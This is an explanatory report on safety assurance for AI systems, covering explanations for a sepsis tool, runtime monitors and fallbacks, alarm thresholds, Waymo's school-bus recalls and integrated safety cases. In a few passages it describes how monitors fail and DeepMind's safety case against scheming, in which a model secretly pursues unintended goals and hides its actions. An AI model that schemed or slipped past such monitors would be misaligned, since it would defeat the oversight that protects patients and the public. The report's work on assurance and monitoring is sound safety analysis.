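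The results for wrong advice conflict most. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanation for a wrong answer, which is what a designer would want. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study on diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, wrong predictions could mislead people whether or not they saw explanations. People who saw explanations seemed to lose more confidence when the AI was wrong, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The results were more hopeful in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of members of the public reading radiology reports. When both they and the AI had started with the wrong answer, seeing the AI's explanation moved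 them towards the right one.

A plausible reason for the conflict is that people can check some explanations but not others. The doctor can check a blood pressure of 58 with an arm cuff. A red patch over the lower left lung shows the doctor where to look, but a doctor who could judge that area confidently might not have needed the AI. Two comparisons in Jackson and colleagues' review found no difference in performance between methods of explaining individual decisions, so the choice of algorithm may matter less than what the user can verify. Testing this guess would require an experiment that varied how easily people could check the explanation while keeping the AI's advice the same.

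### Writing an explainability claim

*Explainability*, assurance guidance from the University of York, sets this objective: "Be able to provide explanations, when required, for decisions taken by the system." It lists several reasons for wanting explanations, including justifying a decision and correcting errors during training. The objective would be too weak as a claim in an assurance case, because a tool could meet it by printing any text.

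A stronger claim for the sepsis tool would specify the reader, the decision and the result: "When the tool recommends a vasopressor because of a false pressure reading, doctors on the unit who see its explanation withhold the drug at least nine times in ten. When the recommendation is correct, they withhold it no more than once in 100." This claim belongs under sub-goal 2 of the invented safety case, on doctors catching errors. The hospital could test it in the same simulation it uses to measure the catch rate.

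That simulation should include a control for explanations that work only because they look scientific. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* gives an example. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations into nonsense without telling the clinicians. If the hospital's doctors accepted the tool's advice just as readily with shuffled explanations, they would not be using the content of the explanations.

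Habli and colleagues instead put the explainability of outputs in the transparency part of the ethical argument, and ask whether the form of an explanation suits the people who receive it. They propose to judge this by Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, which PRAISE also uses. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had already set out the argument that explanations are a kind of conversation and should follow the same rules, and *Explainable AI* (2017) had recommended the maxims as objective criteria, including for visual explanations.

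Habli and colleagues do not prescribe tests for the maxims, but a hospital could devise some:

| Maxim | What the sepsis screen should do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Show the few readings that decided the matter, not all 48 variables. | Doctors can name the decisive reading after ten seconds. |
| Quality | Show only what is true. | Engineers change each reading and confirm that the score moves as the explanation implies. |
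| Relevance | Show facts that bear on giving the drug now, such as the age of the pressure reading. | Doctors say which items they would act on, and designers remove the rest. |
| Manner | Use plain clinical terms and familiar units. | A junior doctor on a night shift can restate the explanation correctly. |

The four maxims are a good way to find bad explanations, and they cover both faithfulness, which engineers can measure, and clarity, which only readers can judge. But an explanation can follow all four and still mislead. "Low blood pressure (58) added 17 points" is short, relevant, clear and true of the model, but false of the patient. An assurance case that relied on the maxims would need to specify whether "true" means true of the model or of the patient, and it would still need evidence about decisions. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists the question of which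 explanation methods work best for assurance in *Our research priorities*.

A hospital without evidence about how explanations affect decisions could still display them and leave them out of the safety argument. But it would have to check that they did no harm, because explanations that make wrong advice more persuasive reduce the share of wrong advice that staff catch, and the safety case depends on that share.

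### Validation or explanation?

Some researchers would put effort into validation instead of explanations. Nicolson and colleagues quote the view that rigorous validation is "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. On this view, a hospital should ask for the same kind of proof that an AI tool works, including tests on patients from other hospitals, and should not be reassured by a heatmap.

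*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* argues that the known problems are not a decisive reason to give up on better methods, especially in medicine, where closer oversight is preferable. Validation is also limited because it measures how often a tool is right across many patients, while the doctor has to decide about one. Misplaced sensors, for example, might be so rare in the validation data that they hardly affect the results.

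Advocates of validation currently have the stronger case on the claim about users. Experiments have not shown that explanations reliably help doctors reject wrong advice, and other measures may protect patients more cheaply. Ordinary software that compared the pressure sensor with an arm cuff could have caught the false reading before the tool used it. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* suggests that telling clinicians how uncertain an output is may matter more than explaining it afterwards. That has risks too. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

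Explanations can also play a smaller part in guarding an AI component instead of trusting it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes them among the ways to reduce the trust placed in AI perception, alongside diverse components and several layers of defence. The explanation is then one more thing to check, and the system does not depend on it alone.

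Validation cannot replace explanation as easily for the other claims. A patient's family cannot learn from the tool's 98% accuracy why she received a drug she did not need. An investigator needs to know that the pressure reading was false and that the tool relied on it. A developer whose model fails validation at a second hospital still has to find out why.

An inherently interpretable model removes part of the choice, because its formula is a faithful explanation and the hospital can validate it like any other tool. If such a model performs as well as an opaque one on the hospital's own patients, the hospital has little reason to buy the opaque one. If it performs worse, the hospital has to decide how many more errors it would accept for a tool its doctors can check by hand.

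## Monitoring the system and its users in operation

Validation shows how well a tool worked on the cases its developers had. After launch, the patients, the staffing and the software all change, and a claim in the safety case can become false without anyone noticing. Some checks during operation trigger an immediate response, such as braking. Others produce evidence over weeks that shows whether the people who approved the system should still believe the safety case.

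### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

The usual runtime assurance architecture has four parts. In a delivery drone that must stay inside a permitted area, they might work like this:

1. An AI component plans the route and steers.
2. A monitor, written as conventional software, compares the drone's position with the boundary.
3. A switch passes the AI's commands to the motors for as long as the monitor finds no problem.
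4. If the monitor finds one, the switch hands control to a simple, trusted autopilot, which turns the drone back or lands it.

If the last three parts work and the switch acts early enough, the drone stays inside the boundary whatever the AI does. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second, needs 50 metres to stop, and checks its position once a second. It can travel 20 metres between checks, so the monitor has to trigger the switch at least 70 metres from the boundary, plus an allowance for errors in position.

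Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of boundary as an example of a guard that engineers can fully assure because it needs no AI. They suggest changing some products to make such guards possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own track would not need to recognise pedestrians or other traffic.

Most fallbacks are crude, so designers want to use them rarely. Nuclear power stations have a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within safe limits, and a shutdown system that stops it if those fail. The safety argument relies on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes shutdowns less frequent. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars. If the main AI classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box that the car can drive over, the emergency system might brake hard at the last moment. A cautious system between the main AI and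 the emergency system could change lanes earlier.

The failure rates of such layers can be multiplied only if their failures are independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that they are. The same fog or strange object can make both the AI and its monitor fail. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million demands. But if the monitor misses even 1% of the AI's failures, they fail together once in a million demands, 100 times as often.

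### What a monitor can check

Physical limits are the easiest to check. For example, the rule that blocks a vasopressor when blood pressure is already high is simple enough for a doctor to review.

A monitor can also check for inputs unlike the training data, such as a child's readings in a tool trained on data from adults. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies runtime monitoring to aircraft that use cameras to land, for which snow on the runway might be such an input. However, the AI may handle an unusual input correctly and fail on one that looks ordinary.

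Confidence is another possible signal. Many models attach a probability to each answer, and a monitor can raise an alarm when it is low. The monitor can also score its own confidence and send doubtful cases to a person. Relying on the model's confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that an object detector's internal signals can look normal while its output is unreliable. It therefore uses a separate, general-purpose model to help train a monitor that directly predicts when the detector has missed a person. This may catch more failures, but the monitor is another neural network that needs assurance.

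Perception is hard to monitor in operation because engineers don't have the labeled images they use to check the detector's output in tests. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a car's local model, which represents what is around it, from its domain model, which represents how those things move. Conventional software can use both models to check whether the car could stop before reaching a cyclist. But if the car fails to detect the cyclist, the local model shows an empty road, so the check passes even if the car couldn't stop in time.

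Engineers can partly make up for this with a second set of sensors that detects objects of any kind and leaves a wide margin around each. They can also check for consistency over time. If a lorry that the car has tracked for ten seconds vanishes, something is probably hiding it. In Tempe, the software kept switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object". A consistency check could have flagged a problem, although it could not have supplied the right label.

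### Ten thousand alarms

When hazards are rare, even a monitor with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million images, of which 100 show a real hazard. If it detects 95% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images, it produces 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

If a person takes 30 seconds to check each alarm, checking them all takes 84 hours. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time. People in this position tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. The monitor's 95% detection rate is then a poor guide to how many hazards people deal with.

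A stricter threshold can be safer even though the monitor misses more. In the table below, the response rates are invented:

| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 13.8% |
| Real alarms that the operator acts on | 60% | 90% |
| Hazards dealt with | 57 | 72 |

The sensitive setting is better only if operators act on more than 76% of its real alarms, and tests of the monitor alone cannot show whether they do.

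A second automatic check might also help. If it kept 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, the operator would see about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. But this assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, and an odd shadow could easily cause both to err.

The standard way to choose a threshold is to compare how bad each mistake is. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as checking a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hazard is above about one in 1,000. About one in 106 of the sensitive setting's alarms is real, so it passes this test on average. However, the calculation assumes that the operator responds to the ten-thousandth alarm in the same way as the first.

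Choosing an alarm threshold is a decision about false alarms, as was Uber's one-second delay in braking. Engineers can measure how misses and false alarms change with the threshold, and human-factors specialists can measure how operators respond at each setting. Neither group has special authority to decide whether a miss is 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Operators should have a say because they know what a shift with hundreds of alarms is like. The people who would suffer from the misses should also have a say, or a regulator should decide on their behalf. One named manager should then approve the setting and review it when the response rate changes.

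### Enforcing ethical rules while a robot runs

The SLEEC rules that ethicists, lawyers and users write for a robot can also be part of a runtime monitor. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents a system for this called SLEEC@run.time. Its example is a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals at a rehabilitation centre. The system runs in a loop:

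1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a temperature of 26°C or more counts as "too warm".
2. An enforcer feeds these conditions into a runtime model, which is an executable version of the robot's nine rules, and gets back any action that the rules require.
3. An executor translates the action into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

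Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising during a session, the robot by default shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot instead encourages them or, if it has already encouraged them, asks on its screen how they want to continue. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In the runtime model, each exception takes effect only if all the earlier ones also apply. A patient who finished every repetition but hurt a knee would therefore see the next exercise. The paper leaves severe physical problems to the robot's other software, but the mealtime rule has the same structure. If a patient is not ready to eat and is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, the robot alerts a nurse to that risk only if the patient is in REM sleep. If the patient is awake, the robot reminds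 them to eat.

The researchers ran 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, and the system chose the expected action every time. They had worked out the expected actions from the same interpretation of the rules. The results therefore show that the software follows the rules, but the tests could not have exposed the problem with the mealtime rule.

The robot received its instruction an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and 99% of the delays were under 93 milliseconds. Running the nine rules took less than two milliseconds of this. In tests with artificial rule sets, the running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but was still under 300 milliseconds for many sets of about 300 clauses. Speed is unlikely to be a problem for a care robot with a few dozen rules.

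Because the rules are separate from the robot's software, experts can revise them and upload a new version while the robot is running. A centre could adapt the rules to a patient's preferences this way. But each upload changes behaviour that was already assured, so the assurance case should specify who may upload rules and what they must check first.

There is little evidence from real use. In the 750 tests, a small wheeled robot was given the conditions directly instead of relying on its sensors. The humanoid robot ran only the exercise rule, and its software did not yet support time limits. Four academics who had all published on SLEEC reviewed the rules, but patients and nurses might have noticed different gaps. The researchers acknowledge that the rules may not cover every ethically relevant situation.

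### Watching people and outcomes

Monitoring the AI system alone cannot show whether drivers are watching the road or doctors are checking its advice. A camera can measure how often a driver looks away, but not whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else. Somebody also has to review the results and act on them. Uber's in-car cameras did little good because the company rarely checked the recordings.

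Hospitals can easily count how often staff override an AI, but the count is hard to interpret. Suppose two hospitals use a sepsis tool that errs in 2% of cases:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that doctors catch | 90% | 40% |
| Correct advice that doctors wrongly overrule | 1% | 2% |
| Overall override rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Cases with an uncaught error | 0.2% | 1.2% |

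The override rates are the same, yet the second hospital lets through six times as many errors. To tell the hospitals apart, reviewers would have to check cases where the doctor accepted the tool's advice. In 500 such cases from each hospital, they should find about one error at the first and six at the second. The reviewers should judge each case before seeing the tool's advice, or they may make the same mistake as the doctor.

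An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. If the tool errs in 4% of cases for a group that makes up 5% of patients, and in 2% for everyone else, the overall rate is 2.1%. After 1,000 patients, the hospital would expect two errors in the smaller group, compared with one at the 2% rate, and the extra error could easily be chance. After 10,000, it would expect 20 compared with ten, which is much less likely to be chance. A small hospital might need to pool its data with others to detect the difference in time to act.

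Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. The law requires some reports, but many depend on staff being willing to admit that something went wrong. A rise in reports may therefore mean that the system has become more dangerous or that staff are less afraid to report problems. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they can show how people prevented harm.

### Does this put staff under surveillance?

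Staff can reasonably object to this monitoring. A camera that watches a driver's eyes also records private moments, and managers can use a log of overrides to rank or discipline doctors. Monitoring can also damage the oversight it is supposed to measure. A junior doctor who knows managers count overrides may stop challenging the tool, and the hospital's figures might then look better while more errors reach patients.

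The case for monitoring is strongest when one person's lapse could kill someone within seconds and nothing else would reveal the lapse, as with the operator of a test car. Pedestrians never agreed to rely on the operator's attention, so they have a strong claim to have it checked. The monitoring could still be limited. The car could measure the operator's gaze, sound a warning and delete the video unless there is a crash.

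A hospital can usually learn what it needs to about its doctors without following individuals. It can plant errors in simulations, review a sample of cases without names, or compare wards or shifts. It could follow the example of the many airlines that analyse flight data under agreements limiting who can link a flight to a pilot. Removing names offers little protection when only two doctors work a night shift, so the hospital would also need a rule against using the data for discipline, and staff representatives should help write it.

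Employers can also use monitoring instead of fixing a badly designed job. Uber had moved from two operators per car to one before the crash. A camera would have helped detect the resulting lapses, but a second operator might have prevented some of them. If monitoring shows that most people lose attention after half an hour, the sensible response is to change the task or the length of the shift.

### When field data reopen a claim

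Monitoring can affect an assurance case only if someone decides in advance which results would put a claim in doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a set threshold. Suppose a safety case claims that a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong. McDermid and colleagues add that autonomous systems should monitor their own health and change how they operate when a sensor fails.

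Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides a recent example. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and stay stopped. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop and then drive past the bus. Waymo explained the cause to the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses, which had not caused this problem until a software update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and moved off.

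Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, three days before police issued the first citation for this behaviour. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. No collisions had occurred.

A hypothetical safety case for these cars might claim that they stay stopped while a school bus shows its signals. That claim would depend on three others: the car recognises the signals, its software gives them priority, and any person it consults gives the right answer. The faulty update disproved the claim about priority, the one Waymo's fix addressed.

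The safety claim about the remote assistant failed on 12 January 2026, when an assistant wrongly answered a question from a Waymo car in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the car stopped for a bus and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. To restore the claim, Waymo would need evidence about its assistants, including what they can see, how long they have to answer and how often they are wrong. It could also programme its cars to stay stopped whenever their own sensors detect flashing lights, whatever the assistant answers, although a false detection could then leave a car blocking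 the road.

People also disagreed about what Waymo should do while the claim was in doubt. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) noted that Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and wanted the cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient. Before announcing the recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison is relevant because human drivers might replace some of the taxis taken off the road, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident. But it does not settle whether parents should have to accept the risk from a known fault, or who should decide.

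In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the first known incident in 2025 did not lead to a citation and schools close for the summer. A better indicator would be the proportion of meetings with a signalling school bus in which the car moved while the signals were showing. By the rule of three, no failures in 10,000 meetings would support a claim of at most three failures per 10,000.

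A company can also respond to a failed claim by narrowing the operating context, so that it can make a smaller claim that its evidence might support. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving when cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA recall notice.

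*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 the recalls of all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The police problem may have a different cause from the school-bus problem, but in both cases cars moved off when they should have waited. Waymo could test for this more widely if its safety case included a general claim that the cars stay stopped until they have permission to move, covering level crossings and firefighters as well as buses and police.

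## Combining the claims in one safety case

Waymo's school-bus failures had at least two causes: a faulty software update and a remote assistant's wrong answer. A software safety case and a separate staff review would each cover only one of these causes. If a single safety case includes claims about both the software and the staff, a reader can see what else is in doubt when either claim fails.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues is the fullest published attempt to connect such claims. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, so that nobody sacrifices them without saying so. "Integrated" means linking ethical, social and engineering claims so that people can trace one to another. "Grounded" means starting from hazards and the operating context, as safety engineers have long done.

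### Four linked arguments

BIG is a set of GSN templates. The ethics argument at the top is the PRAISE pattern. The next level is a system safety argument that follows the SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) method. The level below that contains arguments about individual models. A model trained for one purpose has an argument based on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), and a general-purpose model has a separate template. If a developer adapts a general-purpose model to one task, the safety case can include and link both arguments.

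In practice, the people responsible for each argument might exchange the following:

| Argument | What its writers take from above | What they return |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (PRAISE) | Nothing, since this is the top, but they consult the people affected | A judgement on whether using the system is acceptable |
| System safety (SACE) | Which harms matter, to whom, and which limits on people's choices are acceptable | The risk that remains for each group after all safety measures |
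| Purpose-built model (AMLAS) | Safety requirements for the model and a description of its setting | Test results, including any shortfall |
| General-purpose model | The model's role in the system, if anyone knows it yet | Its dangerous capabilities and the limits of its safeguards |

The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The team argues this separately for use inside and outside the operating context, because people will sometimes use a system outside it. For example, a doctor might use the sepsis tool on a patient with a brain injury, who may need unusually high blood pressure.

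Within the operating context, the team identifies hazardous scenarios, writes safety requirements for them, and divides these into requirements for each component. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The system must therefore detect 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres, and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire starting. Another hazard is that firefighters go to a fire that does not exist, so the system must raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. Meeting the three-hour limit depends on the neural network, when the satellite passes overhead, and how quickly the ground station forwards the alert.

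AMLAS starts from the requirements that the system team sets for the model. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the data stage, the team must show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the requirements. For example, if a requirement concerns patients with high blood pressure, the records must include enough of these patients.

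### What a confidence argument adds

A safety argument gives reasons to believe a claim, and a confidence argument explains how far people can rely on those reasons. In Habli and colleagues' diagrams, small black squares on the arrows show where a confidence argument applies.

Suppose the system team argues that it has controlled every hazard on its list. The confidence argument would explain how the team made the list, who reviewed it, and when the team will update it. The invented case for the sepsis tool assumed that wrongly recommending a vasopressor was the only credible hazard. Anyone writing a confidence argument for this assumption would probably have noticed that it was false.

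Keeping the confidence argument separate from the main safety argument makes the main argument easier to read and gives writers a specific place to discuss doubts. But separation does not ensure that the confidence argument is good, and a team that has overlooked a hazard may be just as confident in its hazard list as a team that has found them all.

### Tracing the sepsis tool

The ethical claim would be that using the tool benefits patients, leaves only a tolerable risk, and distributes both fairly. The possible benefit is large. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die in hospital. Doctors also disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. But the evidence of benefit is weak. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that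 most evidence on using AI to guide fluid treatment is retrospective, meaning it comes from past records rather than trials.

The AI Clinician, the research system that advises on sepsis treatment, also learned from past records. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients into four-hour blocks, with a suggested dose for each block. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

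Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to this system. With clinical experts, they defined four hazards and counted how often doctors' recorded decisions met each definition, in a dataset of 984,269 decision points:

| Hazardous decision | Decision points where it was possible | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
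| Little or no treatment despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| The maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluids despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| The maximum fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The invented safety case allowed the tool to recommend a vasopressor wrongly once in every 1,000 recommendations. Festor and colleagues define giving the maximum dose despite high blood pressure as hazardous, and doctors did this at about three in every 1,000 decision points. Either the invented requirement is stricter than current practice, or the definition includes some decisions that were right. Festor and colleagues suspect the latter, since doctors may deliberately raise the blood pressure of patients with certain brain haemorrhages.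 A project team would therefore have to go back to the doctors to refine the definition before testing the model against it.

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors on three of the four hazards, including the one about vasopressors and high blood pressure. On the hazard of giving no fluids, the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the training data met one of the hazard definitions.

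In total, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original model made 20,079, and the retrained model made 18,929. Retraining reduced the model's hazardous decisions by about 6%. These totals are a poor measure of the vasopressor hazard, because nearly three quarters of the doctors' hazardous decisions involved untreated low blood pressure.

The improvement's effect on patients is also unclear. Festor and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients after safe and hazardous decisions. They estimated the overall value of each model's strategy from past records, and the estimate fell from 99.5 for the original model to 90 for the retrained one, compared with 0 for the doctors. Some fall was likely because the retrained model's score includes the new penalties. But the estimate cannot show whether more patients would survive. The team could tell the people writing the ethics argument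 that the model makes fewer decisions of a kind doctors consider dangerous, but could not yet claim that patients benefit.

### When a test shows a shortfall

*Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (Burden, Jia and colleagues, 2021) covers a different reinforcement learning model, which is a clearer example of one that falls short. Habli and colleagues report the model's results for one hazard, a sudden change in vasopressor dose. A quick cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a quick increase can raise it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

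The researchers counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses as large. The original model made a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The researchers replaced one of the model's inputs with the relative change in dose and added a penalty to its training:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

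A change of 0.6 adds no penalty, while a change of 1.0 adds a penalty of 0.25λ. The researchers choose λ, which sets how strongly the penalty discourages large changes.

| | Large changes, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Retrained model | 170 (8%) |

Habli and colleagues end the example here and describe the new rate as much closer to the doctors' behaviour. The rate is closer, but it is still nearly three times the doctors' rate, and a full safety case would have to address the difference.

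The model team could increase λ. But doctors sometimes make large changes too, presumably with good reason in some cases, so a model that never made them might be dangerous in a different way.

Alternatively, the system team could look for protection outside the model. This protection would have to stop about 65% of the large changes to bring them down from 170 to 60. The experiments on wrong medical advice suggest that doctors might not manage this on their own. A guard made of conventional software could hold back any large change until a doctor confirmed it. The guard would interrupt about one decision in 13, so the hospital would need to test whether doctors considered each request or simply clicked to confirm it. The hospital would also have to check that the delay did not harm patients who needed a large change urgently.

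If too much risk remained after all this, the system team would report it to the people responsible for the ethics argument. Those people could restrict the tool to certain patients, ask patients and their representatives whether the benefit justifies the risk, or decide against using the tool. They could not raise the tolerable level of risk just to match the test result, because then the tool could never fail a test.

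### When the developer doesn't know the use

If a hospital builds its sepsis tool on a large language model, the knowledge needed for the safety case is split between the hospital and the model's developer. The developer knows the model but not the setting, so, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the hospital has to identify the hazards and check that the safety requirements cover them. It then has to show that the model meets those requirements, usually without being able to inspect it.

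The hospital might hope to reuse a safety case from the model's developer. Google DeepMind has published one for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both to understand its own situation and to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. It uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

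Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse this case for an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people. The company wanted a Gemini model to help write the robots' software. The reuse failed for three reasons:

- DeepMind's claim covers use inside Google and relies on Google's oversight of its own staff and systems. A customer who buys the model does not get that oversight.
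- The claim rules out only severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues take to mean more than $1 billion of damage. A robot that crushes one worker would not count.
- The case contains doubts that nobody has resolved.

Barrett and colleagues had to change the decision as well as the argument. They narrowed the model's role from general use to writing code, added controls, and asked only whether the company should invest in developing the controls further. This was a role-playing exercise with little real evidence, so it does not show that the controls would work.

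They recommend that developers supply a component safety case with each model. Makers of parts for industrial control systems, cars and railways already provide something similar, which states the conditions under which their claims hold and what the buyer must do. A language model's safety case would also describe known ways the model can fail and give test results for one exact version. The sepsis hospital could then check whether its own use meets the conditions, and would know to test again after an update.

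This would help, but the hospital would still have to do its share of the work. A developer can report how often a model invents facts in general, but cannot know how often it will misread this hospital's records. Where possible, the hospital should follow Bloomfield and Rushby's advice by putting little trust in the model and relying on guards that the hospital can check.

### Capabilities or systems?

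DeepMind's case focuses on a model's capabilities and the sepsis case on a system in use. Each can omit dangers that the other covers.

A capability-centred case is useful because some abilities are worrying in any setting, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or behaving differently during tests. The developer is best placed to look for them, and one good argument could cover every user. But a model can lack all of these abilities and still recommend the wrong drug. The usual thresholds for severe harm also apply to single catastrophes, so a sepsis tool could kill one patient a week for two years without any incident coming close to them.

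A safety case for a deployed system can cover these deaths, but a hospital's safety team is unlikely to discover that its language model can also break into computer networks. Habli and colleagues therefore propose that developers show with high confidence that a model does not hide its behaviour or undermine oversight, while safety engineers assess the risk of harm once someone has chosen a use for the model.

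*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. It argues that people can design safety into systems but "never solely into AI models". This is right in the engineering sense of "safe", because whether something is safe in that sense depends on its setting. But testing models for dangerous abilities is still worthwhile, since every system built on a model may inherit them.

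The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved towards the wider view, at least in principle. When it published a template for a capability-centred case in 2024, it said that a full case would also need arguments about safety culture and staff training. A 2025 paper from the institute, quoted by Habli and colleagues, said that these safety cases should cover "more than just the technical system". In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, also from AISI, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet write full and correct safety cases for the most advanced models. They listed several unsolved problems, including how to word the top claim and how far test results apply outside the test.

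In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the institute's 2025 paper implies that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest the opposite, because a powerful and opaque model depends more on the organisation around it. They also object that most capability-centred safety cases start when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests at the end are only part of the evidence. A developer who tests only the finished model can claim at most to have found nothing wrong.

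### Which parts have people used?

The parts of BIG have very different track records:

| Part | What people have done with it |
|---|---|
| Safety cases in general | Several industries have used them for decades. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had one in GSN. |
| Ethics argument | Researchers and company staff applied PRAISE in workshops to Dora, the voice agent that calls NHS patients. |
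| System safety argument | Habli and colleagues illustrate it with parts of several projects, including the wildfire satellite. |
| Purpose-built model argument | Festor and colleagues applied much of AMLAS to a working model, using past patient records. They did not cover data management or test the tool at the bedside. |
| General-purpose model argument | DeepMind wrote a case for a real model, but it is unclear whether anyone used it to decide on deployment. |
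| The whole BIG argument | Habli and colleagues give examples of its parts, but do not take one system through all of them. |

The lack of a complete BIG safety case matters because the framework's main contribution is the links between its arguments. Using the parts separately cannot show whether a shortfall in a model's test results would become known to the people who judge whether its use is acceptable. Habli and colleagues say that case studies on real systems are urgently needed.

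### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 shows how a safety case can fail. The official review found that people working on it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open, and the safety case missed the most serious dangers.

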